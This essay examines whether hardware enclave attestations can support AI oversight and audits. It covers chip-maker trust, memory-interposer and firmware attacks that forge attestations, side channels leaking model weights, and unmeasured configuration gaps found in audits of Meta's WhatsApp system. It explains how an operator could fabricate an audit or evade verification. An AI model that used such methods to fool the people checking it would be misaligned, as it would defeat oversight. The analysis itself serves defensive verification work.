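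Caliptra is an open block that chip makers build into a larger chip, such as a processor or GPU. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) reports that each release comes with its test results and that outside firms check the design with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. The block has about 1.64 million logic gates, or about 6.6 million transistors if each gate takes four, as a simple gate does. That is less than 0.1% of a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The circuits that encrypt an enclave's memory and keep other programs out of it are in the rest of the chip, which is usually closed.

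Open designs also don't remove the need to trust whoever certifies the finished chips. Anyone can read OpenTitan's circuit designs, but the certifier could still certify a fake chip.

Tropic Square's TROPIC01, a security chip in Trezor's Safe 7 cryptocurrency wallet, shows another limit. Tropic Square's *Auditable by design* calls the chip "auditable, not fully open" because it relies on licensed parts. These include the random number generator and the circuit that derives a key from the silicon, which someone worried about the origin of keys would want to inspect.

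Outside scrutiny of TROPIC01 has still been useful. Researchers at Ledger, a competitor of Trezor, found that a laser could make the chip skip the signature check on its firmware. Crypto India Magazine's *Trezor and Tropic Square Disclose TROPIC01 Chip Vulnerability in Safe 7 Wallet* covers the June 2026 disclosure. The flaw is harder to fix than most published software bugs, because TROPIC01's maker can't patch the chips it has already sold and had to put a revised version into production.

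### Inspecting samples and building simpler chips

A buyer could check a sample of her chips for tampering, though the inspection would destroy them. In principle, a laboratory can image one layer of a chip under a microscope, remove it, image the next, and compare the result with the design. Harack and colleagues are unsure that this is feasible for advanced chips. Suppose it is feasible and always reveals tampering. If 1% of a buyer's 10,000 chips are altered and she inspects 300 at random, her chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one of the 10,000 is altered, her chance of finding it is 3%.

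Sampling works best against schemes that need many altered chips, such as hiding a large share of a data centre's computation. It works badly when one altered chip is enough, for example to read data that a group of chips shares. It also cannot reveal that someone copied the keys.

Older and simpler chips are easier to inspect, because laboratories can reliably image chips with a single layer and much larger features. They would also be slower, and the slowdown would probably be greatest for AI chips, which have gained the most from recent manufacturing advances. One way to avoid this is to use a simple chip for the checking and treat the fast AI chip as untrusted. Alternatively, parties who distrust each other could watch an advanced chip being designed and made. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance to this from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, the dominant manufacturer of advanced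 chips, because it could expose their trade secrets.

### Keys from the silicon itself

A physically unclonable function derives a key from small, random variations in how a chip was manufactured. For example, when a memory cell powers up, slight differences between its transistors push it towards 0 or 1, and thousands of cells together form a pattern unique to that chip. The chip corrects for the few cells that change between starts and turns the pattern into a key. The maker doesn't choose the key and doesn't need to store it.

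Gloria Z treats this as the one case where the origin of keys doesn't have to be taken on trust. That seems too generous. A buyer still has to know that a public key belongs to a genuine chip and not to a laptop. She normally learns this from the maker's certificate, but the maker could issue the same certificate for a laptop's key. She also has to trust the circuit, since a rigged one could use a secret the maker already knows.

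The method is more useful if the parties keep their own list of keys. Inspectors could watch the installation of each chip, record its public key, and afterwards accept only keys on the list. They would then reject a fake chip even if it had a new certificate. They would still have to trust the chip's design and the factory, but not how the maker handles its certifying keys.

### Two vendors on one machine, or two platforms

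A verifier can also demand evidence from more than one maker. For its service on Google Cloud, Apple requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. The machines contain Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concludes that an attacker could not break the chain of trust by compromising only one of the three companies.

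How much this helps depends on which vendors vouch for which component, and Apple's announcement does not specify this. NVIDIA's signature on a GPU is no evidence that the processor is genuine, and a fake processor could read a prompt before the GPU received it. Titan is a plausible second source of evidence for the processor. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Google uses it to protect the integrity of the hardware and the startup process. But Google also runs the data centre, so its signature is almost no obstacle to Google itself, though it is a real obstacle to a thief with Intel's keys.

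Google has also brought in DigiCert to provide independent attestation, according to InfoQ. That helps with the concern that Google checks its own machines. But if DigiCert relies on the chip makers' certificates, it would accept a forged certificate just as any other verifier would.

*Attestable Audits* suggests a different way to use several vendors: repeat the whole audit on separate platforms. The auditor might run it once on an Intel server and once on an AMD server, and each party could choose which attestation to trust. The drawback is that the model's weights and the secret test must then be loaded onto both servers.

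Suppose each of two platforms has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, so that an attacker can forge its attestations and read its secrets. The 10% figure is invented.

- The attacker can forge both attestations: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%
- The attacker can read the secrets on at least one platform: 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

Both figures would be 10% with one platform, and they would be 0.1% and 27% with three. The 1% applies only if the verifier requires matching results from both platforms. If she accepts whichever attestation the company shows her, the chance of a successful forgery is also 19%, because the company can show her the forged one.

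Two signatures on one machine avoid the extra copy. If the phone sends a prompt only after both signatures check out, a completely fake machine has a 1% chance of getting the prompt, on the same assumptions. The risk of a leak is higher than 1%, because the second signature does not protect the prompt if someone breaks the genuine processor's isolation.

Using chips from two vendors can protect a stored secret better than one vendor's chip could, but it can't do the same for a running model. Trezor's wallet encrypts its master secret with keys from two companies' security chips and stores the result on the main processor. Tropic Square quotes Trezor's technology chief as saying that an attacker would have to defeat all three chips. But a processor has to decrypt a model to run it, and the platform that decrypts it holds the secret on its own.

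Harack and colleagues suggest that two independently designed devices could hash the same network traffic. The hashes should match, and only the inspected party's device would copy the readable data. The other party would get a second check without a copy of that data, provided that its device can't secretly send data out.

### Are vendors in one country independent?

The 1% figure holds only if the two makers' risks are independent. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Google are all American companies, and one government could put pressure on all of them. Suppose half of each maker's 10% risk comes from a 5% chance that the government compels both at once, and the remaining risks are independent. The chance that both are compromised is then about 5.3%. Adding more vendors from the same country would not bring it below 5%.

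Vendors can also share a factory or a design. AMD and NVIDIA both rely on TSMC for their most advanced chips. If both also use Caliptra, a flaw in that block could affect both. Bryankel argues that a consistent design lets companies focus on securing one thing. That may well be worth it, but it makes evidence from the two vendors less independent. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), Caliptra's technical committee consists of its four founding companies. All four are American.

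Openness lets a researcher in any country look for the flaw, but it does not help with a secret order to sign a false certificate.

### A dishonest operator and a rival state

Trusting the chip maker is usually reasonable when the threat is a cloud company that wants to save money by swapping a model or skipping a filter. Without an enclave, the customer has to trust the cloud company's administrators and all the software that manages its machines. An enclave replaces most of this with what Asad and colleagues call "concentrated trust in one" company, the chip maker. The cloud company does not have the chip maker's certifying keys. The chip maker has little reason to share them to help a client save money, because one exposed forgery would give every customer grounds to doubt its other attestations.

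This argument fails when the operator and the maker are the same company. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, the parties had to trust Amazon as both hardware vendor and cloud company. The attestations are useful against a dishonest AI developer, but not against Amazon. The argument is also weaker for users who fear their own government, since a court or an intelligence agency may be able to compel the maker to cooperate.

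The chip maker's commercial interest offers little protection between rival states. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model in secret could order a domestic company to certify false keys and keep quiet about it. Gloria Z thinks it is likely unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors headquartered in one country.

With American chips, an attestation from an American data centre would be poor evidence for Beijing, because the American government might be able to forge it. Washington might still accept an attestation from a Chinese data centre, as long as nobody in China had extracted a key from a finished chip. If every machine also had to provide a second signature from a Chinese root of trust, neither government could forge the evidence alone.

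Each country would then have to accept the other's security chip in its own data centres, and would reasonably suspect that the chip was being used to spy. The chip would probably have to be simple enough to inspect, or the two countries would have to build it together. There is some precedent for this. Harack and colleagues point out that American and Soviet technical teams developed nuclear verification methods together, and that work on the equipment for checking missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty began years before the treaty was signed.

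## Physical attacks and side channels

An honest chip maker is little help if someone can extract the keys from a finished chip. The second premise is that nobody has done this or broken the isolation around a running enclave. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers repeatedly did both on Intel and AMD servers, in one case with less than $50 worth of parts.

An attacker who breaks the isolation of one server can read or change what that server holds. If they also extract its signing key, they can forge attestations on any other computer and deceive everyone who accepts that key.

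### Tapping the memory

A server's memory modules plug into slots on the motherboard. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot and can read or alter the data passing between them. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to memory, but four recent attacks got past the encryption. Today's cloud servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

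| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost of parts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Listens | About $1,000 | Forged SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects data to other addresses | Under $50 | Access to SGX memory, forged AMD attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Listens | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, secrets from AMD enclaves |
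| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 | Control of TDX machines, forged TDX attestations |

According to Keysight (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM both work because the processor encrypts memory without checking that the contents are intact and current. The attacks worked only on older servers, so an operator could defend against them by buying newer ones.

In *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues tapped a server's memory for under $1,000 with second-hand electronics, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which an operator already has. The attack takes three minutes, according to a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

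On Intel servers, an enclave holds the key that certifies each machine's attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from machines that Intel rated "UpToDate", its status for a machine with every current security update. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no protection. A verifier who checks the signature, the certificates and the update status finds nothing wrong.

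They also extended the attack to NVIDIA's protected GPUs. A GPU's attestation covers only the GPU, so the verifier relies on the confidential virtual machine to report which GPU the machine is using. With a forged report for the virtual machine, the researchers could present a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran a chatbot's user interface and a programming tool this way, without any enclave, and still passed NVIDIA's checks. An AI developer could use the same method to fabricate an entire audit.

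On AMD's newest servers, the researchers recovered a program's signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, but did not report recovering the key that signs AMD's attestations. *TEE Anchor* draws the same distinction, noting that Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can reach them.

A service can make the damage worse by giving every server the same secret. Chuang and colleagues broke into one enclave on Secret Network, a blockchain designed for confidential contracts, and obtained the master key that all its validators share. An AI company that encrypted its model's weights with one key shared by all its servers would run the same risk.

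### Why the encryption has these gaps

The memory encryption on these servers is deterministic. In simplified form,

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

where E is the encryption function. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. An observer can't decrypt it, but can notice the repetition. When the data has only a few possible values, as happens at some steps of making a digital signature, she can learn which ciphertext stands for which value. Enough such observations reveal the signing key.

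Intel's earlier SGX for consumer chips resisted this kind of attack because it varied the encryption on every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. *TEE Anchor* adds that Intel discontinued the consumer version partly for performance reasons.

A rough calculation shows the difficulty. To vary the encryption, the processor can add a counter that goes up with each write:

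ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

The processor needs the counter again to decrypt, and there are far too many counters to keep inside the chip. If they sit in ordinary memory, an attacker can put back an old counter together with the old data. The processor therefore needs a second layer of counters to protect the first, a third to protect the second, and so on until the last layer fits inside the chip. If each 64-byte piece of memory has an 8-byte counter, and each layer covers the one below in the same way, the counters take up about a seventh as much space as the data (1/8 + 1/64 + … = 1/7). Covering 512 megabytes takes 8 layers, and covering a terabyte takes 12. The extra space is manageable. Delay is probably a bigger problem, because a chip can keep most of the counters for a small memory close by but has to fetch many of those for a large one.

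Existing chips can't get this protection. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update could change the memory encryption. A program can protect itself to some extent by mixing a changing number into its data, so that ciphertexts stop repeating. A news article quoted in the comments under Schneier's post describes a version that adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data. That would double the memory the data takes up, which is a lot for a language model, though a program might do it only for its keys.

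Hiding repetitions would still leave servers open to *DDRop*, which doesn't read anything. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that drops selected writes to memory. The processor later reads the old contents, which decrypt correctly, and can't tell that they are out of date. Engineers call the missing guarantee freshness. The interposer runs at the memory's full speed, and someone can install it in minutes. After that, the attacker works entirely in software.

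On Intel TDX, the researchers used DDRop to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory and restore its original state without the victim noticing. They also started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted one, so the processor signed a valid report that misidentified the software. An optional stronger mode of TDX blocks the attack on the victim's machine but not the forged measurement. The forged measurement is the more serious result for AI oversight, because a dishonest operator would be the one starting the virtual machine.

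### Attacks through firmware

Some recent attacks need no physical contact with the machine. Under AMD's rules for SEV-SNP, customers must trust the processor, its microcode and the firmware of a small security coprocessor inside the chip. Customers do not have to trust the hypervisor, which runs a server's virtual machines, or the motherboard's startup firmware, because the operator controls both.

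*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that uses that untrusted firmware, which helps configure the network that carries data between parts of the chip during startup. The security coprocessor then fills in a table that records who may use each page of memory. AMD's design assumed that the coprocessor's writes would reach memory. The researchers found that malicious firmware could divert them, so the table stayed empty while the coprocessor reported a successful start. The hypervisor could then read and change a customer's memory and forge attestation reports.

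The Fabricked attack has no equipment cost. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it succeeded every time. AMD learned of the attack in August 2025 and published fixes for three generations of processors in April 2026.

New attacks soon followed the fix. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, tricked the same coprocessor by changing the addresses of devices inside the chip. In *Mior* (2026), the coprocessor's writes go to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The card can return the expected values when the coprocessor checks its work, so the startup looks normal. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the method for reading and changing memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the team gave a malicious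 virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. *Mior* describes its attack as unrelated to Fabricked and to the fix for it. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August 2026 and planned to send server makers the remaining update in December.

These papers concern AMD, but that is poor evidence that Intel's chips are safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel too but gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. They could examine AMD's because AMD publishes more documentation and some source code. A verifier who compared vendors only by counting published flaws would therefore favor the one whose chips are harder to inspect.

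### Side channels

For AI, side channels mainly threaten the secrecy of a developer's weights and an auditor's test. But if a side channel leaks a signing key, the attacker can also forge evidence.

Memory addresses are one source of leaks. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues showed that someone with physical access can watch which addresses an enclave uses. These addresses reveal little about many programs, but some large language models send each token through only a few of their many blocks of weights, chosen partly based on the token. If such a model ran in a server's main memory, the addresses would give an observer clues about the text. Running the model on a GPU with memory inside its own package prevents an interposer on the server's memory modules from observing those addresses.

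Repeated ciphertexts also leak information. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that used them to extract AI model weights. Programmers often protect cryptographic code by making its timing and memory accesses independent of the secret. Chuang and colleagues recovered keys from such code because the repeated ciphertexts revealed the values themselves. AMD had also added an option that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer bypasses the hypervisor.

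Timing can reveal data left in a processor's cache, the small, fast memory inside the chip. *SKYFALL*, published in November 2026, builds on flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025 and exploits gaps in the fixes. When the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of the virtual machine's saved state stays in the cache, where the hypervisor can recover it. The Hacker News reports that the researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They had changed that machine's software to pause at the right moment, but they say a real attacker could step through the program until the key appeared. AMD dates its microcode fix to August 2026.

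The features that make processors fast can also let an operator interfere with an enclave. StackWarp, described in The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), uses an undocumented control setting to corrupt a program's record of where it is in its work. The researchers could compute a private key from a single faulty signature made with it. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released the main fixes in July and October 2025, before its publication in January 2026.

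Processors also keep performance counters, which count events such as completed instructions and cache misses so that engineers can tune software. An operator who could read these counters while an enclave ran would get a rough record of its activity, so a design has to hide the counters or accept the leak.

Protected GPUs add another side channel. For each step of an answer, the virtual machine and the GPU exchange many encrypted messages through memory that the operator can see. An operator who counted these messages could probably estimate how long the answer was and how quickly the model produced it. This would reveal almost nothing about the weights, but it might help her guess which of several known prompts a user had sent. Padding answers to a standard length and sending them at a steady pace would hide this information, but would slow replies and waste some computation.

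### Physical attacks when the operator is the suspect

Chip makers patch the firmware flaws, but Intel and AMD consider the interposer attacks out of scope. Intel's bulletin *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change the company's earlier position on such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

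This position makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. The bank worries about hackers, other customers and perhaps a careless administrator. The cloud company has guards and cameras, and would lose a great deal if its technicians were caught tapping memory. Chip makers designed server enclaves for this setting and left physical security to whoever runs the building.

Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Intel and AMD did not promise protection against physical access, but many customers thought they were buying it, and vendors and cloud companies have encouraged that belief by advertising protection even from the cloud provider.

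An AI regulator is in a worse position than the bank, because the operator is often the company the regulator wants to check. A developer that owns its data centre can take a server out of the rack, work on it for a month and put it back. The parts cost very little compared with the data centre. A developer that rents its servers would need the cloud company's help to do this, so an attestation is better evidence in that case.

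Even this advantage disappears if the verifier accepts any genuine chip. The attacker can buy a server of the right model, extract its key at home and use it to sign a report about an imaginary machine, without going near the guarded data centre that is being audited. A verifier therefore has to know which machine signed a report and who has had access to it, and a standard attestation gives no evidence of either.

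Attackers other than the owner can also gain physical access to the hardware. KU Leuven (2025), where researchers developed the Battering RAM attack, mentions data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance, and says the attack leaves no trace. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering in transit and legal orders to grant access.

### The case against relying on enclaves

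Civil-liberties groups have drawn a broad conclusion from attacks like these. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in 2025, discusses Meta's plan to process WhatsApp messages with AI inside enclaves. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so normally only the people in a conversation can read it. The plan lets a user send messages to Meta's servers for a summary, and Meta promises it can't read them there.

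People use end-to-end encryption so that they do not have to trust the company that carries their messages. The ACLU's *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* points out that this company now owns the machine that decrypts them, and that it may face hackers, court orders, political pressure or a change of heart by its owner. If someone forced Meta to extract the key from one server, any computer with a copy of that key could pose as an enclave, and users' phones would encrypt their messages to it. The ACLU concludes that Meta can probably read the messages if it wants to cheat or has to. A short post of the same title by the article's author, dkg, recommends running the AI on the user's device.

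Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, take a similar position for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They point out that end-to-end encryption gives a mathematical guarantee that the company can't read a message. They worry less about AI features that run on the phone than about those that need so much computation that they run on the company's servers.

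Nobody knows how to break well-made encryption at any price, but researchers with skill and access have broken enclaves for between nothing and about $1,000. A messaging company that replaces encryption with an enclave therefore weakens its promise, even if no one ever exploits the change.

Defenders of enclaves compare them with ordinary chatbots, which aren't end-to-end encrypted. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, considers enclaves the most credible way to combine the best AI models with reasonable protection for data. If someone already types her medical questions into an ordinary chatbot, an enclave would improve her privacy, because an employee would have to mount an attack to read the conversation instead of simply looking it up in a database.

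Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different users. The defenders' comparison usually fits AI oversight better. A regulator can't move a company's model onto her own phone, and without an enclave she has to rely on the company's word or on what inspectors can see during a visit. But the ACLU's argument about the owner of the machine still fully applies to her. She has to assume that the company could extract a key, and ask what would prevent or reveal the extraction.

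### Guarded machines and untargeted requests

Patching is the simplest response to the critics, and it works for flaws like Fabricked, though others may be found later. For interposers, the alternative is to prevent physical access to the memory and accept attestations only from machines protected this way.

Apple, unlike Intel and AMD, includes physical attackers in its threat model. For Private Cloud Compute, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. Users' phones require a certificate that the server gets only after these checks.

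These measures make an undetected interposer much less likely if Apple is honest. They offer less protection against Apple, which organises the inspections, or against a government that could order Apple to skip one. A regulator could use the same method but choose the observer.

Apple also tries to limit what an attacker gains from compromising some of its servers. Each request carries a single-use credential that proves the user is authorized without identifying them, and a relay run by an outside company hides the user's IP address. The load balancer therefore can't steer a chosen person to a compromised server, and Apple designed the system so that auditors can statistically test the load balancer's choices for bias.

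Suppose, as an invented example, that a service has 1,000 servers, an attacker controls one of them, and each phone encrypts its request so that any of five servers can decrypt it. The attacker could then decrypt about 0.5% of requests. The chance that it could decrypt at least one of a user's requests is about 10% if the user sends 20 (1 − 0.995²⁰) and about 63% if the user sends 200. A frequent user may well lose some privacy by chance, but an attacker who wants to read a particular person's requests has to compromise a large part of the service and risks discovery with each server it compromises.

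This protects users' privacy but does not protect an audit, because a company that wants to forge a test result needs only one machine's stolen key and can direct the auditor to that machine.

Apple's ledger of its Google Cloud machines would stop an attacker who extracts a key from a second-hand server, because the ledger would not list that server's chip. A key extracted from a listed machine would still be accepted, so the ledger's security depends on how well those machines are protected.

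### Who vouches for the machine

*TEE Anchor*, a 2026 design from the Japanese company Acompany, lets any organisation create this kind of list. Every Intel, AMD or Arm server chip with enclave support has a unique number, and the organisation that looks after a machine signs a certificate for its chip's number. A verifier first checks the ordinary attestation, then checks that the chip number in it matches the organisation's certificate. An attacker with a key from another machine fails the second check, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the other chip's number. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects a break-in, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

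AMD and Intel offer similar schemes. AMD's attestation key without a chip number has an advantage here because it ties a report to a particular cloud company. Intel has published a mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsements, which lets a machine's owner vouch for it. Intel offers this as a countermeasure to attacks, even though it calls those attacks out of scope.

All of these designs assume that the organisation protects its machines well and does not want to attack them. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers with access to the organisation's own servers. If an AI developer vouches for its own data centre, a regulator must still trust the developer it is trying to check.

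The design does allow someone else to sign. Inspectors could visit a data centre, seal the servers, record the chip numbers and issue the certificates from their own office, then revoke the certificate of any server with a broken seal. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that do not fully trust each other, already does something similar. Its members keep a joint registry of where chips are located, using evidence such as physical witnesses and tamper-evident radio tags, and add new entries by majority vote. *TEE Anchor* presents this as a heavy burden, which it is for a company that only wants to identify its own servers, but the witnesses and the vote make it valuable to rival companies or countries.

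Inspectors would then rely on seals and cameras for part of the evidence. This makes enclaves less appealing, since they were supposed to make inspection visits unnecessary. But a seal on a server is much easier to check than everything the server has computed in the past year.

### How long an attestation stays good

A flaw discovered later can undermine trust in an attestation even though its digital signature still verifies. Every flaw in this section existed before anyone announced it, so an attestation that looked sound when it was issued may turn out to come from a machine that its operator could have controlled.

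Take three audits on AMD servers of the newest generation that Fabricked affected, all logged in the first half of 2026:

| Audit logged | Firmware | Who could have forged it |
|---|---|---|
| January | Before the Fabricked fix | Anyone who had found Fabricked, or learned of it privately |
| May | Before the Fabricked fix | Anyone who had read the published paper and controlled the server |
| May | With the Fabricked fix | Anyone who had found Mior, or another flaw still unknown |

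The two audits on old firmware have equally valid signatures and the same version number, but the January audit is better evidence because few people knew the attack method then. By May, the paper and the researchers' code were public, so an operator who still hadn't installed the fix, deliberately or not, had an opportunity to use the attack. A verifier can tell the two audits apart only if she has a record of their dates in a place the operator can't alter, such as a transparency log.

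The May audit on fixed firmware is safe from Fabricked, because the update also gave the chip a new signing key. But AMD's first fix for Mior dates from August. In the first half of 2026, even a fully updated server of this generation had at least one serious flaw that the public did not yet know about. The same may well be true of the second half. Unmitigated Risk (2026), an essay by a writer who believes in the technology, says hardware roots of trust have a demonstrated "shelf life".

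When a version proves vulnerable, it seems better for verifiers to keep entries logged before the disclosure, with less confidence in them, and to reject new entries from that version after a short period for installing the fix. Rejecting every attestation from the version would invalidate almost every audit within about a year, and accepting them all would give operators a reason to keep vulnerable servers. Fabricked was published eight months after it was privately reported. Verifiers did not know during those months that attestations from the affected machines were weak, although AMD and the researchers did.

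Stolen keys are harder to deal with than firmware flaws, which have a disclosure date and a fix. Someone who steals a key with an interposer can keep the theft secret, and the key still has the best possible security status. Even if the theft is discovered and the chip maker revokes the key, nobody may know when it was stolen, so every report it ever signed becomes suspect. For these attacks, a log entry is more useful if it also records the chip's number, who had access to the machine at the time, and the results of any inspection of its seals.

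If a flaw casts doubt on an audit, the best remedy is often for the company to install the fix and rerun the same test on the same weights, which their hash identifies. On a GPU, this costs very little for a small model. Larger models would cost more, though rarely enough to rule out a repeat each time a serious flaw is disclosed.

Repeating an audit can't undo a leak. If the operator used the flaw to copy the auditor's secret questions, the company may have trained its next model on them, and the auditor needs new questions. Past events can't be repeated either, so the reliability of a user's receipt for a harmful answer, or of a record that a server deleted a pupil's essay last spring, depends on how secure the hardware was at the time.

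## What the measurement leaves out

Even if the chip works as claimed and nobody has broken it, an attestation covers only what engineers put into the measurement. The third premise is that the measurement includes everything that affects how the service behaves. If it doesn't, the signature, the certificates and the log entry can all be valid even though the system behaves differently from the one outsiders inspected.

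The best-documented example is Private Processing, Meta's system for running WhatsApp's AI features in enclaves on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Before launch, Meta gave two security firms access to the source code, and both firms' reports are public.

### Settings, hardware tables and old firmware

Six consultants from Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's Private Processing system in February 2025, assuming that the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 findings, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16 fully and four partly before launch. The eight it left open were low-severity or informational. Two serious findings were only partly fixed. One was that phones would accept attestation reports signed with keys that researchers had already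 extracted from AMD chips, and some of those keys are freely available online. The other was that outsiders could not rebuild the software from its source.

The clearest gap in the measurement was a settings file. The host machine gave each confidential virtual machine a disk image with settings, certificates and proofs from the transparency log, none of which the measurement covered. One file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra file of code before its own. An employee could have put malicious code on the disk image, named the file like a log proof so that the startup script would copy it, and pointed LD_PRELOAD at it. The code would have run with full privileges and could have copied every message, while users' phones still received a valid attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we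 learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports that the system now accepts only harmless characters in these variables and checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

The hardware tables had a similar problem. An operating system reads these tables at startup to learn what devices the computer has, and they can contain small programs that it runs. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies them. The auditors wrote a table for a fake device and used it to write a test value to an address they chose in the virtual machine's memory. An attacker could use the same method to read messages or keys. The measurement stayed the same because AMD's chip does not hash these tables at launch. Meta switched to a custom bootloader that checks them, and according to Trail of Bits, tampering with the tables now changes the measurement.

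In two other serious cases, the measurement was correct but the phone failed to check something else. An attestation includes the version of the chip's firmware, and WhatsApp required a recent version. But the firmware fills in that number, so an attacker who had taken over old firmware could report the latest version. AMD's certificate for the signing key also contains the version, and old firmware cannot obtain the key for a newer version, so the phone now compares the two numbers.

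The attestation report also contained no nonce from the phone, so someone who broke into an enclave once and stole its connection keys could present the same report from a fake server indefinitely. Meta now includes a nonce from each connection, which is one of several ways to guarantee that a report is fresh.

### A second opinion

NCC Group, the other firm, spent 115 person-days on its review. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four, and left one open because it planned further work.

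Some of these findings were new. For example, the hypervisor could attach a virtual network card that the confidential virtual machine would switch on automatically, which gave data a way out. Meta blocked such cards. Others overlapped with those of Trail of Bits, but the two firms often disagreed about how serious they were:

| Flaw | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured settings file | High | Low |
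| Firmware version not checked against the certificate | High | Low |
| Log proofs that never expire | Informational | Medium |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. NCC Group's rating includes how hard a flaw is to exploit, while Trail of Bits rates that separately. But the two teams also noticed different things about the settings file. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group describe a file of network addresses and port numbers that someone could change without detection. Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits saw that the same file could make the machine run any code. A regulator who had read only the NCC Group report would have considered this flaw minor.

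Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended that attestation cover the complete configuration, but this was impractical for the network settings, which can change quickly. Meta instead restricted the configuration file to a fixed list of variable names, with values of at most 50 characters made up of letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores.

These settings are still outside the measurement, so a reviewer has to consider what the software would do with the worst value it accepts. A bad port number would probably cause no serious harm. Limiting the accepted values would not work for the instructions given to a language model, because harmful instructions can be written in ordinary letters.

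### From launch to the running service

AMD's chip measures a virtual machine only once, at launch. Later, an AI service loads much of what matters, including the model. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how the company extends the guarantee to what the service loads after launch.

The launch measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and its startup options, and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains the hash of the main one and checks it. The main file system includes a program called the attestation agent, which checks whatever the machine loads afterwards against the transparency log. The agent collects the log proofs in a bundle and places a hash of the bundle in a free field of the chip's report. In simplified form, the chip produces

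signature over (launch measurement, H(public key), H(bundle))

The chip signs the bundle's hash without checking what the hash represents. A verifier can rely on the hash only because the launch measurement identifies the agent and reviewers can examine the agent's code. The guarantee for everything loaded later therefore depends on the agent working correctly.

The phone also relies on the measured software to check the GPU. The virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU, compares it with NVIDIA's reference values and a built-in list of the versions Meta uses, and shuts down if they do not match. At the time of the audit, the software did not perform this check. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a summary of all 28 findings, rates the omission as high severity. A phone could have confirmed every byte of the software on the processor without any evidence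 that the GPU, which does most of the computation, was genuine.

A chain like this still describes only what the machine loaded, so it does not reveal a later break-in. Meta's servers now create a new report for every connection, which shows that the report is recent, but the launch measurement inside it dates from the machine's last restart.

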